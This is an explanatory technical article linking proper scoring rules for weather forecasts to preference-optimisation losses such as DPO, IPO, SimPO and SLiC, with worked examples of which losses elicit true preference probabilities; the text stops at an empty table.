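# Proper scoring rules and preference optimisation: what preference losses reward and where probability goes

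## Scoring rules, preference data and the losses built on them

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea from about 1950, at first to grade weather forecasts. Preference optimisation is a much newer family of methods for adjusting a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to text. The methods use judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Each method lowers a loss, a number that depends on the model's probabilities and the recorded judgements. Several of these losses have the same mathematical form as scoring rules for rain forecasts.

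Developers train on preferences to make preferred responses more likely, but those responses often become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which the preferred and dispreferred responses both lost probability during training while the gap between them grew. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so other responses must gain whatever these two lose. Faulty optimisation may not be the cause, because the loss might be able to fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. To find out whether it can, one has to know what the loss rewards.

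### Marking a forecast

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a scoring method that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this temptation "hedging". It arises because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. His score for probability forecasts takes the squared difference between each possible outcome's forecast probability and 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, then sums these squares over the outcomes and averages the sums over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

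Brier's worked example uses ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. A forecaster with no skill would have scored 0.42 by giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time, or 0.44 by giving 0.2. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he hoped to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

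At about the same time, the statistician I. J. Good had a similar aim and suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, in a September 1951 lecture reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back at least to Good's paper. Under this score, a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

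The general definition is short. Write p for the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, q for the forecaster's report, and ℓ(q, y) for the loss when outcome y occurs. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) ℓ(q, y).

The rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and every q, so that no report has a lower expected loss than the true one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. A forecaster who does not know the true probabilities calculates the expected loss from their own beliefs and, by the same inequality, minimises it by reporting those beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, which only flips the sign and the inequality. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) treats them as losses, as people who train language models do.

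Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8, and compare an honest report of 0.8 with a report of 1.0.

| Scoring rule, as a loss | Expected loss of reporting 0.8 | Expected loss of reporting 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: −ln(probability given to what happened) | 0.500 | infinite |
| Brier: squared errors, summed over rain and no rain | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear: 1 − (probability given to what happened) | 0.32 | 0.20 |

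Under the logarithmic loss, the honest forecaster, who reports 0.8, has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.223, when it rains and −ln 0.2, or 1.609, when it does not, which averages 0.500. A forecaster who reports that rain is certain has no loss when it rains and an infinite loss when it does not. Reporting 0.99 instead makes the expected loss finite, but it is still 0.929. The Brier loss is milder, at most 2 on a dry day, and its expected value is also lowest for the honest report.

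The linear loss is the probability a forecaster did not assign to the outcome that happened. Under this loss, the overstated report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, 0.20 against 0.32. For a true probability p and a report q, the expected linear loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − (2p − 1)q, which is a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line slopes down, so the best report is q = 1, whether the true chance is 0.51 or 0.99. The expected Brier loss is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p), a parabola with its lowest point at q = p. Gneiting and Raftery show the same fault in the linear score for continuous quantities. When the truth is a standard normal distribution, a uniform forecast over a narrow interval around the centre scores better than the true distribution.

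The zero-one score lies between these cases. It gives the forecaster a point whenever the outcome they rated most likely occurs. If the true chance is 0.8, reports of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all score 0.8 points on average. The honest report is among the best but scores no better than many others, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The difference matters for training a model because only a strictly proper rule makes the true probability the single best report.

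Subject to some technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event can be built from a convex curve (one that bends upwards). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy, in 1956, with a general characterisation of proper rules for finitely many outcomes, and cites Savage's 1971 work for the use of such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version of what statisticians call the Savage representation. In the rain example, any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a proper rule. When the forecaster reports q, we draw the tangent to the curve at q and pay the forecaster its height at 1 if it rains, or its height at 0 if it does not. If the true chance of rain is p, the expected payment is the height of that tangent at p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the expected payment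 cannot exceed the height of the curve at p, and the forecaster achieves this maximum by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report achieves it, and the rule is strictly proper.

### Ordinary training on text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In ordinary training, the loss at each position in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is the same logarithmic score, applied to tokens instead of weather.

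Next-token training with log loss is strictly proper for the distribution that produced the text, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. The score at each position is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probability for each next token equals the true probability in the source of the text. If four in five documents with a certain opening continue with the word "rain", the best possible model gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 at that point. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gets each of these right also gets the distribution over whole passages right.

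The logarithmic score is also practical to compute because it needs only the probability of the passage that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. A Brier score on whole passages would need a sum over every possible passage. With a vocabulary of V tokens and passages of up to T tokens, there are on the order of V to the power T of them. To train with the Brier score, Shao and colleagues had to apply it token by token. They cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that every proper local score is the logarithmic one, up to a scale factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies the same theory of scoring rules in a setting where the likelihood cannot be computed, and trains with a different strictly proper rule.

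The price of a wrong report under the logarithmic score has a name of its own. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected loss of reporting q minus the expected loss of reporting the truth:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

The KL divergence between a true probability p and a reported probability q is the expected log loss added by reporting q instead of p. It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. For example, reporting 0.99 when the true chance is 0.8 raises the expected log loss from 0.500 to 0.929, so the divergence is 0.429. Preference training uses KL divergence to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point.

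All this describes only where the loss is lowest. How close a real model comes to that minimum depends on the amount of data, model size and training procedure. The distribution at the minimum is that of the text, including its mistakes, so if most documents repeat a false belief, the next-token forecast that minimises the loss favours it too.

### Comparisons and rewards

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (l for "loser"). Razin and colleagues describe two ways of getting such records. Developers can sample two candidate responses from the model and ask human or AI raters to pick one, or they can take pairs from an existing dataset. Either way, the record holds only the result of one comparison, not a measure of how good a response is or how often a good model ought to produce it.

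The result of a comparison depends on a preference probability, η, which is the probability that a rater shown two particular responses to a prompt prefers a given one of them. Raters disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so η may be far from both 0 and 1. If eight in ten raters prefer response A to response B, η for A is 0.8. A single label that names A as the winner is one random outcome with that probability, just as a rainy day is one outcome when there is some chance of rain.

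The standard tool for turning comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and sets the preference probability for response A over response B to

η = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any real number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, corresponds to a preference probability of 0.8. Only the gap counts, and adding 100 to both rewards changes no prediction.

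Developers first put this model to work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose usual stages Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations and keep a frozen copy, the reference model π_ref. They then train a separate reward model on the comparisons by minimising −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the logarithmic loss on the event that the recorded winner wins. Finally they train the policy π, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, to maximise

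E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the objective would be linear in the policy's probabilities, like the linear score in the rain example, and a policy could maximise it by putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

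### How DPO removes the reward model

Running reinforcement learning against a learned reward is complex and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) replaced it with a single loss on the policy. The method, DPO, relies on the penalised objective having an exact solution. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Find the best policy for a known reward. Define Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), a sum over every possible response, and let π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Dividing by Z(x), the normalising constant, makes these probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the penalised objective into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at π = π\*.

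2. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

3. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The model subtracts one reward from another, and both belong to the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.

4. Replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and fit it to the recorded comparisons by maximum likelihood, that is, with the logarithmic loss.

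The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where the average runs over the records in the preference data. A small case shows the cancellation at work. Let a prompt have three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Let A have a reward of ln 4 and the others a reward of 0, and set β = 1. The unnormalised weights are 2, 0.25 and 0.25, so Z = 2.5 and the best policy gives the responses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A's probability has risen by a factor of 1.6 and B's has fallen to 0.4 of what it was. The ratio of the two factors is 4, its logarithm is the reward gap between A and B, and the sigmoid of that gap is 0.8, the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A. None of the last three numbers required Z.

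Z is easy to compute over three responses but infeasible over every text a language model could write, so DPO is practical because Z cancels. The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Margins, links and calibration

The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin, m. In DPO, m is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, where a log-ratio is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the DPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. After some training, the policy gives them −45 and −61. The log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected one by 19, so m = 0.1 × (−5 + 19) = 1.4. The loss on this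 pair has fallen from ln 2, or 0.693, at the start of training, when m = 0, to 0.220, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable than it was.

Reading a margin as a forecast requires a link, an invertible function that maps probabilities to real-valued scores. DPO's link is the log-odds, ln[η/(1 − η)], where η is the preference probability. It maps a probability of 0.8 to a margin of 1.386, and its inverse, the sigmoid, maps 1.386 back to 0.8. DPO pairs this link with the log loss. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the log-odds is the canonical link of the log loss, meaning the one derived from the loss itself, and that the log loss is strictly proper. Other preference losses also use a margin but apply a different function to it.

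Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier, which should be correct on 80% of the inputs for which its confidence is 80%. The same test works for preferences. Among all the pairs for which a model implies a 0.8 chance that raters prefer response A, raters should have preferred A in about 80%. The labels A and B must be assigned independently of which response raters preferred, because if A were always the chosen response, the observed frequency would be 100% whatever the model predicted.

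The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The calibration check for reward models in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses ten groups of equal width. For each group it returns the average predicted probability, the observed frequency and the number of cases, which are enough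 to compute the ECE.

A low ECE is easier to get than a good score. The unskilled forecaster in Brier's example, who said 0.3 every time and saw rain on three days in ten, had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.42. The real forecaster's score was 0.19. Brier noted that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this sharpness. A strictly proper score measures both calibration and sharpness.

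Training on a strictly proper loss tends to produce calibrated models. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the evidence strong that models trained only on next-token prediction are typically calibrated about the next token. They explain that a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by taking some probability away from its favoured answers. Long training on a log loss should therefore produce this adjustment, at least where the model can learn it fairly easily.

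### A probability about a pair, or a distribution over responses

To elicit a quantity is to reward reports of it so that the true value is the best report. One might hope to elicit two different quantities with a preference loss, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

The preference probability η is a single number for a pair of responses, the probability that raters prefer A to B. DPO's loss has the right form for estimating it. If m is the margin of A over B, the expected loss on the pair is −η ln σ(m) − (1 − η) ln σ(−m). This is the expected logarithmic loss of a forecaster who reports a σ(m) chance of rain when the true chance is η.

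The other is the policy, a whole distribution over the responses to a prompt, from which the model draws its answers to users. Next-token training elicits such a distribution because its records are samples from the distribution the model has to match. The records in preference data are samples of raters' choices, which don't directly specify how often each response should appear, however many there are. The target is also partly the developers' decision, since π\* depends on β and the reference model as well as on what raters like. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that DPO performs maximum likelihood on the probability that one response beats another, whereas supervised fine-tuning performs it on the probability of the output itself.

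In the example with A, B and C, a distribution over the three responses has two free parameters, and a comparison of A with B constrains only one. A real prompt has too many possible responses to list. The derivation of DPO includes a term that depends on all of them, the normalising constant Z(x), but it cancels.

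## Which preference losses elicit true preference probabilities

Because Z(x) cancels, DPO's loss on a pair of responses is the log loss of a forecast of which one raters will prefer. Many later methods also use a margin but apply a different function to it, and some of these functions do not reward an honest forecast. We can find which ones do with a short calculation on a single pair.

### The test for one pair

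Take two responses, A and B, and let m be the margin of A over B. With probability η raters pick A, and the loss is φ(m), where φ is whatever function the method applies to the margin. With probability 1 − η they pick B. The two responses then swap places in the record, the margin changes sign, and the loss is φ(−m). The expected loss on the pair is

R(m) = η φ(m) + (1 − η) φ(−m).

The best margin for each value of η is the m that minimises R. If different values of η always have different best margins, the best margin determines η, so the loss elicits the preference probability. If η = 0.6 and η = 0.8 have the same best margin, we cannot tell from the margin which of the two is true, however much data we have.

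Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, solved this problem for differentiable losses in general. At the minimum the slope of R is zero, so η φ′(m) = (1 − η) φ′(−m), where φ′ is the slope of φ. Solving for η gives

η = φ′(−m) / [φ′(−m) + φ′(m)].

The right-hand side is the inverse link. If it rises steadily with m, then φ is a proper composite loss, meaning that it is a proper scoring rule when this link is used to convert the margin to a probability. Reid and Williamson prove that no other link makes the loss proper, except where the loss has flat stretches. Converting margins to probabilities with a different function will give wrong probabilities, even with a perfectly trained model.

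The calculation assumes the model can set each pair's margin freely. A policy cannot always do this, because it has only one score per response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when it cannot, Bradley-Terry training finds the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation, measured by KL divergence.

### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

DPO uses the logistic loss, φ(m) = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). The inverse link reduces to η = σ(m), so the best margin is the log-odds of η, which is 0.405 when η = 0.6 and 1.386 when η = 0.8. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, that a function of the prompt and two responses minimises DPO's expected loss if and only if it equals the preference log-odds.

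They also bound how much accuracy we lose by stopping short of the minimum. If we use the sign of the margin to predict which response a rater will pick, our accuracy falls below the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess expected loss. An excess of 0.005, for example, lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. At η = 1, no finite margin is best because the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting*.

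Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a square instead. Write h for the log-ratio gap, which is DPO's margin before β multiplies it. In the form given in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the loss is (h − 1/(2τ))², where τ sets the penalty strength. With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, and the expected loss on a pair is

η(h − 5)² + (1 − η)(h + 5)².

With τ = 0.1, IPO's expected loss is smallest at a gap of h = 5(2η − 1), which is 1 when η = 0.6 and 3 when η = 0.8. The gaps differ, so IPO passes the test. Its inverse link is the straight line η = ½ + τh.

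IPO's loss is the Brier score of a probability forecast, up to a constant factor. If q = ½ + τh is the forecast probability that the chosen response wins, the loss equals (1 − q)²/τ², or 100(1 − q)² when τ = 0.1. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar interpretation by a different argument, describing IPO as linear regression on the probability that the chosen response is preferred.

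Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, φ(m) = max(0, 1 − m), which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1 and stays there. For margins between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − (2η − 1)m. This decreases as the margin grows when η is above one half, so the best margin is at least 1. Beyond 1, the loss stays at zero when A wins but keeps growing when B wins. The best margin is therefore exactly 1 for every η strictly between one half and 1, so it is the same at η = 0.6 as at η = 0.8.

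The linear score for rain forecasts has the same fault. If we read q = (1 + m)/2 as a probability, the hinge loss for m between −1 and 1 is 2(1 − q), twice the linear loss. *SLiC-HF* (2023) uses a general target δ in place of 1, which only moves the shared best margin to δ. It also adds a next-token loss on a target text to keep the model near its starting point, but that term contains no information about how many raters preferred A.

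The hinge loss does elicit the majority's choice. Reid and Williamson call a loss classification calibrated at a threshold c if minimising it reveals whether the true probability is above or below c, and the hinge loss is calibrated at one half. They prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when it is classification calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues set a weaker requirement for the losses in their family, which must slope downwards at a margin of zero. This condition is related to recovering the majority's choice, and the hinge loss satisfies it.

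Slightly smoothing the hinge loss is enough to make it elicit the true preference probability η. Reid and Williamson consider the family φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(α(1−m)))/α, which has no corner and closely resembles the hinge loss when α is large. With α = 10, the best margins are 0.93 for η = 0.6 and 1.11 for η = 0.8. With α = 100, they are 0.993 and 1.011. These still identify η in principle, but a small error in fitting the margin would hide the difference between a narrow majority and a large one.

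### Target margins and home advantage

Some methods subtract a constant from the margin m so that the chosen response has to win by more. The best known is *SimPO* (2024), which drops the reference model, scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token, and adds a target margin γ to the Bradley-Terry model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting probability that the chosen response wins as σ(m − γ), so the loss is −ln σ(m − γ).

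With γ = 1, the best margin is 0.73 when η = 0.6 and 2.15 when η = 0.8. The loss passes the test, but not with DPO's link. A plain sigmoid turns 2.15 into 0.90 and 0.73 into 0.68, so someone who checked the calibration of a perfectly fitted model this way would wrongly find it overconfident. The valid inverse link is

η = σ(m + γ) / [σ(m + γ) + σ(γ − m)],

and it returns 0.6 and 0.8.

SimPO's own formula, σ(m − γ), does not return 0.8 either. At the best margin of 2.15, it gives A a 0.76 chance of beating B and, with the roles reversed, B a 0.04 chance of beating A, so the two add up to 0.80 instead of 1. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou and colleagues use a model of human choice that allows raters to abstain, and they show that target margins fit this model as long as γ is not negative. The missing 0.20 can then be read as the probability of abstaining. However, ordinary preference data name a winner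 for every pair, so nothing in the data corresponds to a 20% rate of abstention.

Zhou and colleagues also describe the target margin as a "home advantage", a term from sports statistics. A football model might put the home side's chance of winning at σ(r_home − r_away + 1), where the home side is known before the match. If A is at home, the margin r_A − r_B that fits η = 0.8 is 1.386 − 1 = 0.386, and if B is at home it is 1.386 + 1 = 2.386. A preference dataset could have a home side if raters tended to favour whichever response they saw first.

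SimPO's constant works differently because the result determines which response gets it. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) explicitly treats the losing response as the home team, so B is at home if A wins and A is at home if B wins. Zhou and colleagues correctly prove that adding a constant to one of the two parts of a proper scoring rule leaves it proper. Their proof covers a true home advantage, but not the expected loss in SimPO's training, where the constant switches responses with the label. That loss is also proper, but for the reason given by Reid and Williamson's formula with the link above. Even a negative γ would pass in the symmetric calculation.

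The constant can also vary from pair to pair. *AMaPO* (2025) describes a variant called ODPO that takes the offset for each pair from the difference between two scores given by an external reward model. Suppose that model scores A one point above B. The offset is then 1 if raters choose A and −1 if they choose B, so it favours A whichever response they choose. The best margin is the log-odds plus 1, or 2.386 at η = 0.8. Recovering η requires subtracting the pair's offset first, so the same margin on two pairs can correspond to different probabilities.

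### A loss and its partner

The main theorem of *DPO Unchained* seems to settle the question for nearly every loss. A scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has two parts, the loss if the event happens and the loss if it does not. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly increasing loss as one part, and any strictly increasing function from margins to probabilities, there is a second part that makes the whole rule strictly proper. The loss need not be convex. They conclude that designers can choose the loss freely without worrying about which model of human choice goes with it.

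The proof constructs the second part of the loss from the first. Let q be the forecast probability of rain and ℓ₀(q) the loss on a dry day. For the combined loss to be proper, the loss on a rainy day must have slope −ℓ₀′(q)(1 − q)/q. For example, the linear loss ℓ₀(q) = q is improper if the loss on a rainy day is also linear. The construction instead gives q − ln q as the loss on a rainy day. If the true chance of rain is p, the expected loss is then q − p ln q, which is lowest at q = p, so the combined loss is proper.

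Preference training cannot use a specially built partner, because it applies the same function whichever response wins, φ(m) when A wins and φ(−m) when B wins. The theorem therefore helps only if the partner it supplies is the mirror image of the original. Zhou and colleagues show that this holds for symmetric losses with their canonical links, including DPO's. It does not hold for all strictly monotone losses, and the soft Kemeny loss of An and colleagues is a counterexample. Its simplest form, φ(m) = σ(−m), falls strictly as m grows, but with q = σ(m) it equals 1 − q, the linear score again. Its best margin is infinite for every η above one half. This suits the loss's purpose of imitating a voting rule that counts disagreements between a ranking and the voters.

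Another counterexample is the loss that Zhou and colleagues tried on a real model. They modified the exponential loss, e^(−m), for badly wrong predictions so that it could never exceed a cap, a. Reid and Williamson's formula shows that the unmodified exponential loss, applied to a pair, has a best margin of half the log-odds, so it elicits η through the inverse link σ(2m). The cap limits the range of η that the loss can elicit. With a = 3 and η = 0.8, the exponential loss's best margin of 0.693 has an expected loss of 0.775 under the capped loss. An unlimited margin has an expected loss of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, because the model is wrong a fifth of the time and its loss is never more than 3. An unlimited margin is best for every η above 9/13, or about 0.69, so the loss distinguishes 0.55 from 0.65 but not 0.75 from 0.95. This threshold rises to 0.90 with a = 6 and to about 0.96 with a = 10.

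Zhou and colleagues tested the bent loss by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on preference pairs for 200 steps of eight examples each. Another language model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the bent loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10. They call this a toy experiment and treat it only as a reason to try non-convex losses more widely. Two runs leave a lot of room for noise, but the results do not favour properness. The bent losses that elicit η over the narrower ranges (a = 3 and a = 6) did better than the exponential loss, which elicits it everywhere, and the one with the widest range (a = 10) did worse.

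IPO is the opposite case, a loss that passes the test although the theorem does not cover it. Its square is not monotone. With τ = 0.1 it falls until the log-ratio gap reaches 5 and rises after that, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such losses can misbehave in optimisation. But the best gap, 5(2η − 1), always lies between −5 and 5, where the loss is strictly falling and the link gives a valid probability. The rising part comes into play only when a model overshoots. A gap of 8 corresponds to a "probability" of 1.3 and has the same loss, 9, as a gap of 2, which corresponds to 0.7. Zhou and colleagues therefore have a point about training, but IPO's minimum still identifies η. (Their table of variants gives IPO's inverse link as (1 + τm)/2, which belongs to a differently scaled square. For the loss above it is ½ + τh.)

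For a loss applied symmetrically to both label orders, then, being strictly monotone is neither enough to guarantee properness nor necessary for it.

### More than two outcomes

There are many proper scoring rules for two outcomes. With three or more, the log loss is the only one that uses just the probability of the outcome that occurred, a result known as Bernardo's theorem. DPO depends on this property. In its derivation, the KL penalty makes the reward of a response depend only on that response's probability, apart from a term that cancels. Zhou and colleagues generalise the derivation by building the penalty from other proper scoring rules over responses, then prove a more general version of Bernardo's theorem.

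To see why this holds for smooth losses, let ℓ(q) be the loss when the forecast gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, and let p be an outcome's true probability. If reporting the true probabilities minimises expected loss, p ℓ′(p) must be the same for every outcome. Otherwise the forecaster could lower the expected loss by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. With three outcomes, we can hold the first probability fixed and vary the second, letting the third make up the difference. The value of p ℓ′(p) for the first outcome does not change, so it cannot change for the second either. Since p ℓ′(p) is constant, ℓ(p) is a multiple of ln p plus a constant. The argument fails with two outcomes, because fixing one probability fixes the other.

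The loss (1 − q)², where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs, can reward misreporting. The three responses from the DPO derivation have true probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Reporting these gives an expected loss of 0.194, while reporting 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06 gives only 0.188. The full Brier score avoids this by also adding the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not occur, but it then depends on the forecast probabilities of all the responses.

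Besides Bernardo's 1979 proof, Zhou and colleagues cite an unpublished result that McCarthy mentioned in 1956, a proof by Savage in 1971 and one by Dawid in 2007. Earlier versions assumed that the loss was smooth, or that it had the same form for every outcome. The new proof needs neither assumption. Zhou and colleagues also state the theorem for losses that are proper at just one true distribution, but this claim is too strong. If three outcomes are equally likely, the loss (1 − q)² is also lowest at the true distribution. The theorem does hold for losses that are proper at every distribution, which is what "proper" usually means.

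Most variants are safe from this theorem because they keep the KL penalty or DPO's log-ratios. Zhou and colleagues place IPO, SimPO and SLiC in this group. They see a real risk in methods that change how the reward depends on the probability, such as AlphaPO, which replaces the logarithm with a power function. If the power is −1, the corresponding loss is 1/q up to a constant, and the best report for true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. A penalty built on such a loss need not be lowest at the reference model, so moving away from that model could lower the penalty even when it brings no gain in reward. The framework does not cover some other variants, including one based on the χ² divergence.

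One safe replacement for the KL penalty treats every response as a separate yes-or-no forecast and adds up the losses. If response i occurs, the log version of this loss is −ln p_i for that response plus −ln(1 − p_j) for every other response j. Computing the sum over all responses would be as impractical as computing Z(x), but subtracting the scores of two responses cancels every term that involves a third. This leaves the difference between the two responses' log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Zhou and colleagues identify this as the design behind ORPO, a method that trains without a reference model.

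All this concerns the penalty from which developers derive a loss. It does not make the resulting loss on pairs a scoring rule for the whole distribution over responses.

### How many losses pass

For pairs, any smooth convex loss is proper if its slope is negative and rises steadily towards zero as the margin grows. As the margin of A over B increases, the pull towards a larger margin weakens and the pull towards a smaller one strengthens. The two therefore balance at exactly one margin, which increases with η, the true probability that A is preferred to B. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) listed the squared, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses as proper composite more than a decade before DPO.

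Tang and colleagues put six classification losses into the same preference objective, and only the hinge loss fails the test. The Savage loss, which passes, is φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^m)². With q = σ(m) it equals (1 − q)², so it too is the Brier score up to a constant factor, this time with DPO's link. It is bounded, so it cannot be convex, but the margins that minimise its expected value are the same as DPO's.

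Even a loss designed to ignore the strength of a preference can elicit its probability. An and colleagues' soft Copeland loss imitates a voting rule that counts only who wins each contest. It rewards the sign of the margin through a function that soon levels off, and adds a small penalty, (λ/2)m², to keep the best margin finite. They prove that the best margin has the sign of the majority's preference. A stronger majority increases the expected reward for a larger margin but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the best margin also rises with the preference probability η. With τ = 1, β = 4 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.89 for η = 0.6 and 1.32 for η = 0.8.

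Losses that fail to elicit true preference probabilities usually have a corner or level off. RRHF, a method for ranking responses, uses the hinge max(0, −m), which has a corner at zero. This ranking term does not elicit even the majority's choice, since the best margin is 0 for every η strictly between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues include it in their framework as the limit of a smooth loss, (√(μ² + m²) − m)/2, as μ shrinks to zero. For any positive μ, the smooth loss does elicit η, with best margins of 0.204μ and 0.75μ for our two values of η. In the limit both margins are zero, so η can no longer be recovered from them.

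DPO, IPO and SimPO are all pairwise proper, so pairwise properness cannot explain the differences between them. A lack of pairwise properness also cannot explain why chosen responses lose probability under DPO.

Losses that pass the test still differ in their links. With β = 0.1, DPO's best margin at η = 0.8 requires a log-ratio gap of 13.86, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about a million relative to the reference model. IPO with τ = 0.1 requires a gap of 3, which multiplies them by about 20. At η = 1, IPO's best gap is still only 5, while DPO's is infinite. Tang and colleagues tested several losses on an example with three responses and raters who never disagree. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converged on a single response even with β = 1. It stayed closer to the reference model under the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses. Properness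 doesn't explain this difference, because the hinge loss fails the test while the squared and truncated quadratic losses pass it.

Proper losses also differ in which errors they penalise most. Reid and Williamson describe a proper loss as a weighted mixture of simple losses, each of which penalises only forecasts on the wrong side of some threshold c. The squared loss weights all thresholds equally. The log loss gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, and the exponential loss gives it about 127 times the weight. The weights make no difference to the minimum if a model can match every η, but otherwise they determine which pairs it fits badly.

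The choice of loss appeared to matter less than the choice of β when Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models of 700 million parameters with losses from their family. They used a larger model to compare 2,000 summaries with those of the reference model. Peak performance was similar across the losses, usually at a β between 0.1 and 1.

The table gives the results of the pairwise test. For IPO, m stands for the log-ratio gap with τ = 0.1.

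| Loss | φ(m) | Best m at η = 0.6 and 0.8 | Inverse link | Elicits η? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
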